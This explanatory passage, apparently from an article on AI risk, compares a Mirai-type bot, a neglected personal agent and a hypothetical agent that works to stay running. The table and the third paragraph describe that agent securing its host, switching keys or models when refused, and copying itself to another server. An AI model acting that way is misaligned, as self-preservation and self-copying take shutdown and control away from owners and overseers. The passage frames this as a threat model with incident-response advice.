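| | Mirai-type bot | Neglected agent | Agent that works to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without new orders | searches for more victims | works through its checklist every half hour | also looks after its host, accounts and copies |
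| After a power cut | disappears until reinfection | restarts | restarts, while any copy elsewhere keeps running |
| If police seize a botnet's control server | can't receive attack orders from it | carries on | carries on |
| If the model company refuses the key | carries on | can't act, but the computer stays online | tries another key or model |
| Security fixes | not installed | not installed | installed |

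The Mirai-type bot is the easiest to remove, with a restart and a new password. Until then, its main victims are strangers.

The neglected agent may do no harm for months. It might keep answering email for an owner who no longer reads the replies, or follow an instruction that stopped making sense when the owner changed jobs. Meanwhile, the weak password and missing security fixes make a break-in more likely, and an intruder would gain access to the owner's accounts as well as the computer. Unplugging the machine and canceling the key and logins would solve the problem.

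The agent that works to keep itself running is hypothetical. Models have shown several of the necessary skills in separate tests, usually after a person supplied the goal or the tools, but no personal agent is known to have combined them all. Such an agent might replace the weak password and install every update, which would protect the mini-PC from criminals better than in either of the other cases. It might also have put its 50 kilobytes of files on a free server elsewhere.

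The standard fix for an infected computer is to wipe it and reinstall everything. If an agent has copied itself to another machine, doing this first could be a mistake, because the agent's files and logs might be the only record of where the copy went.
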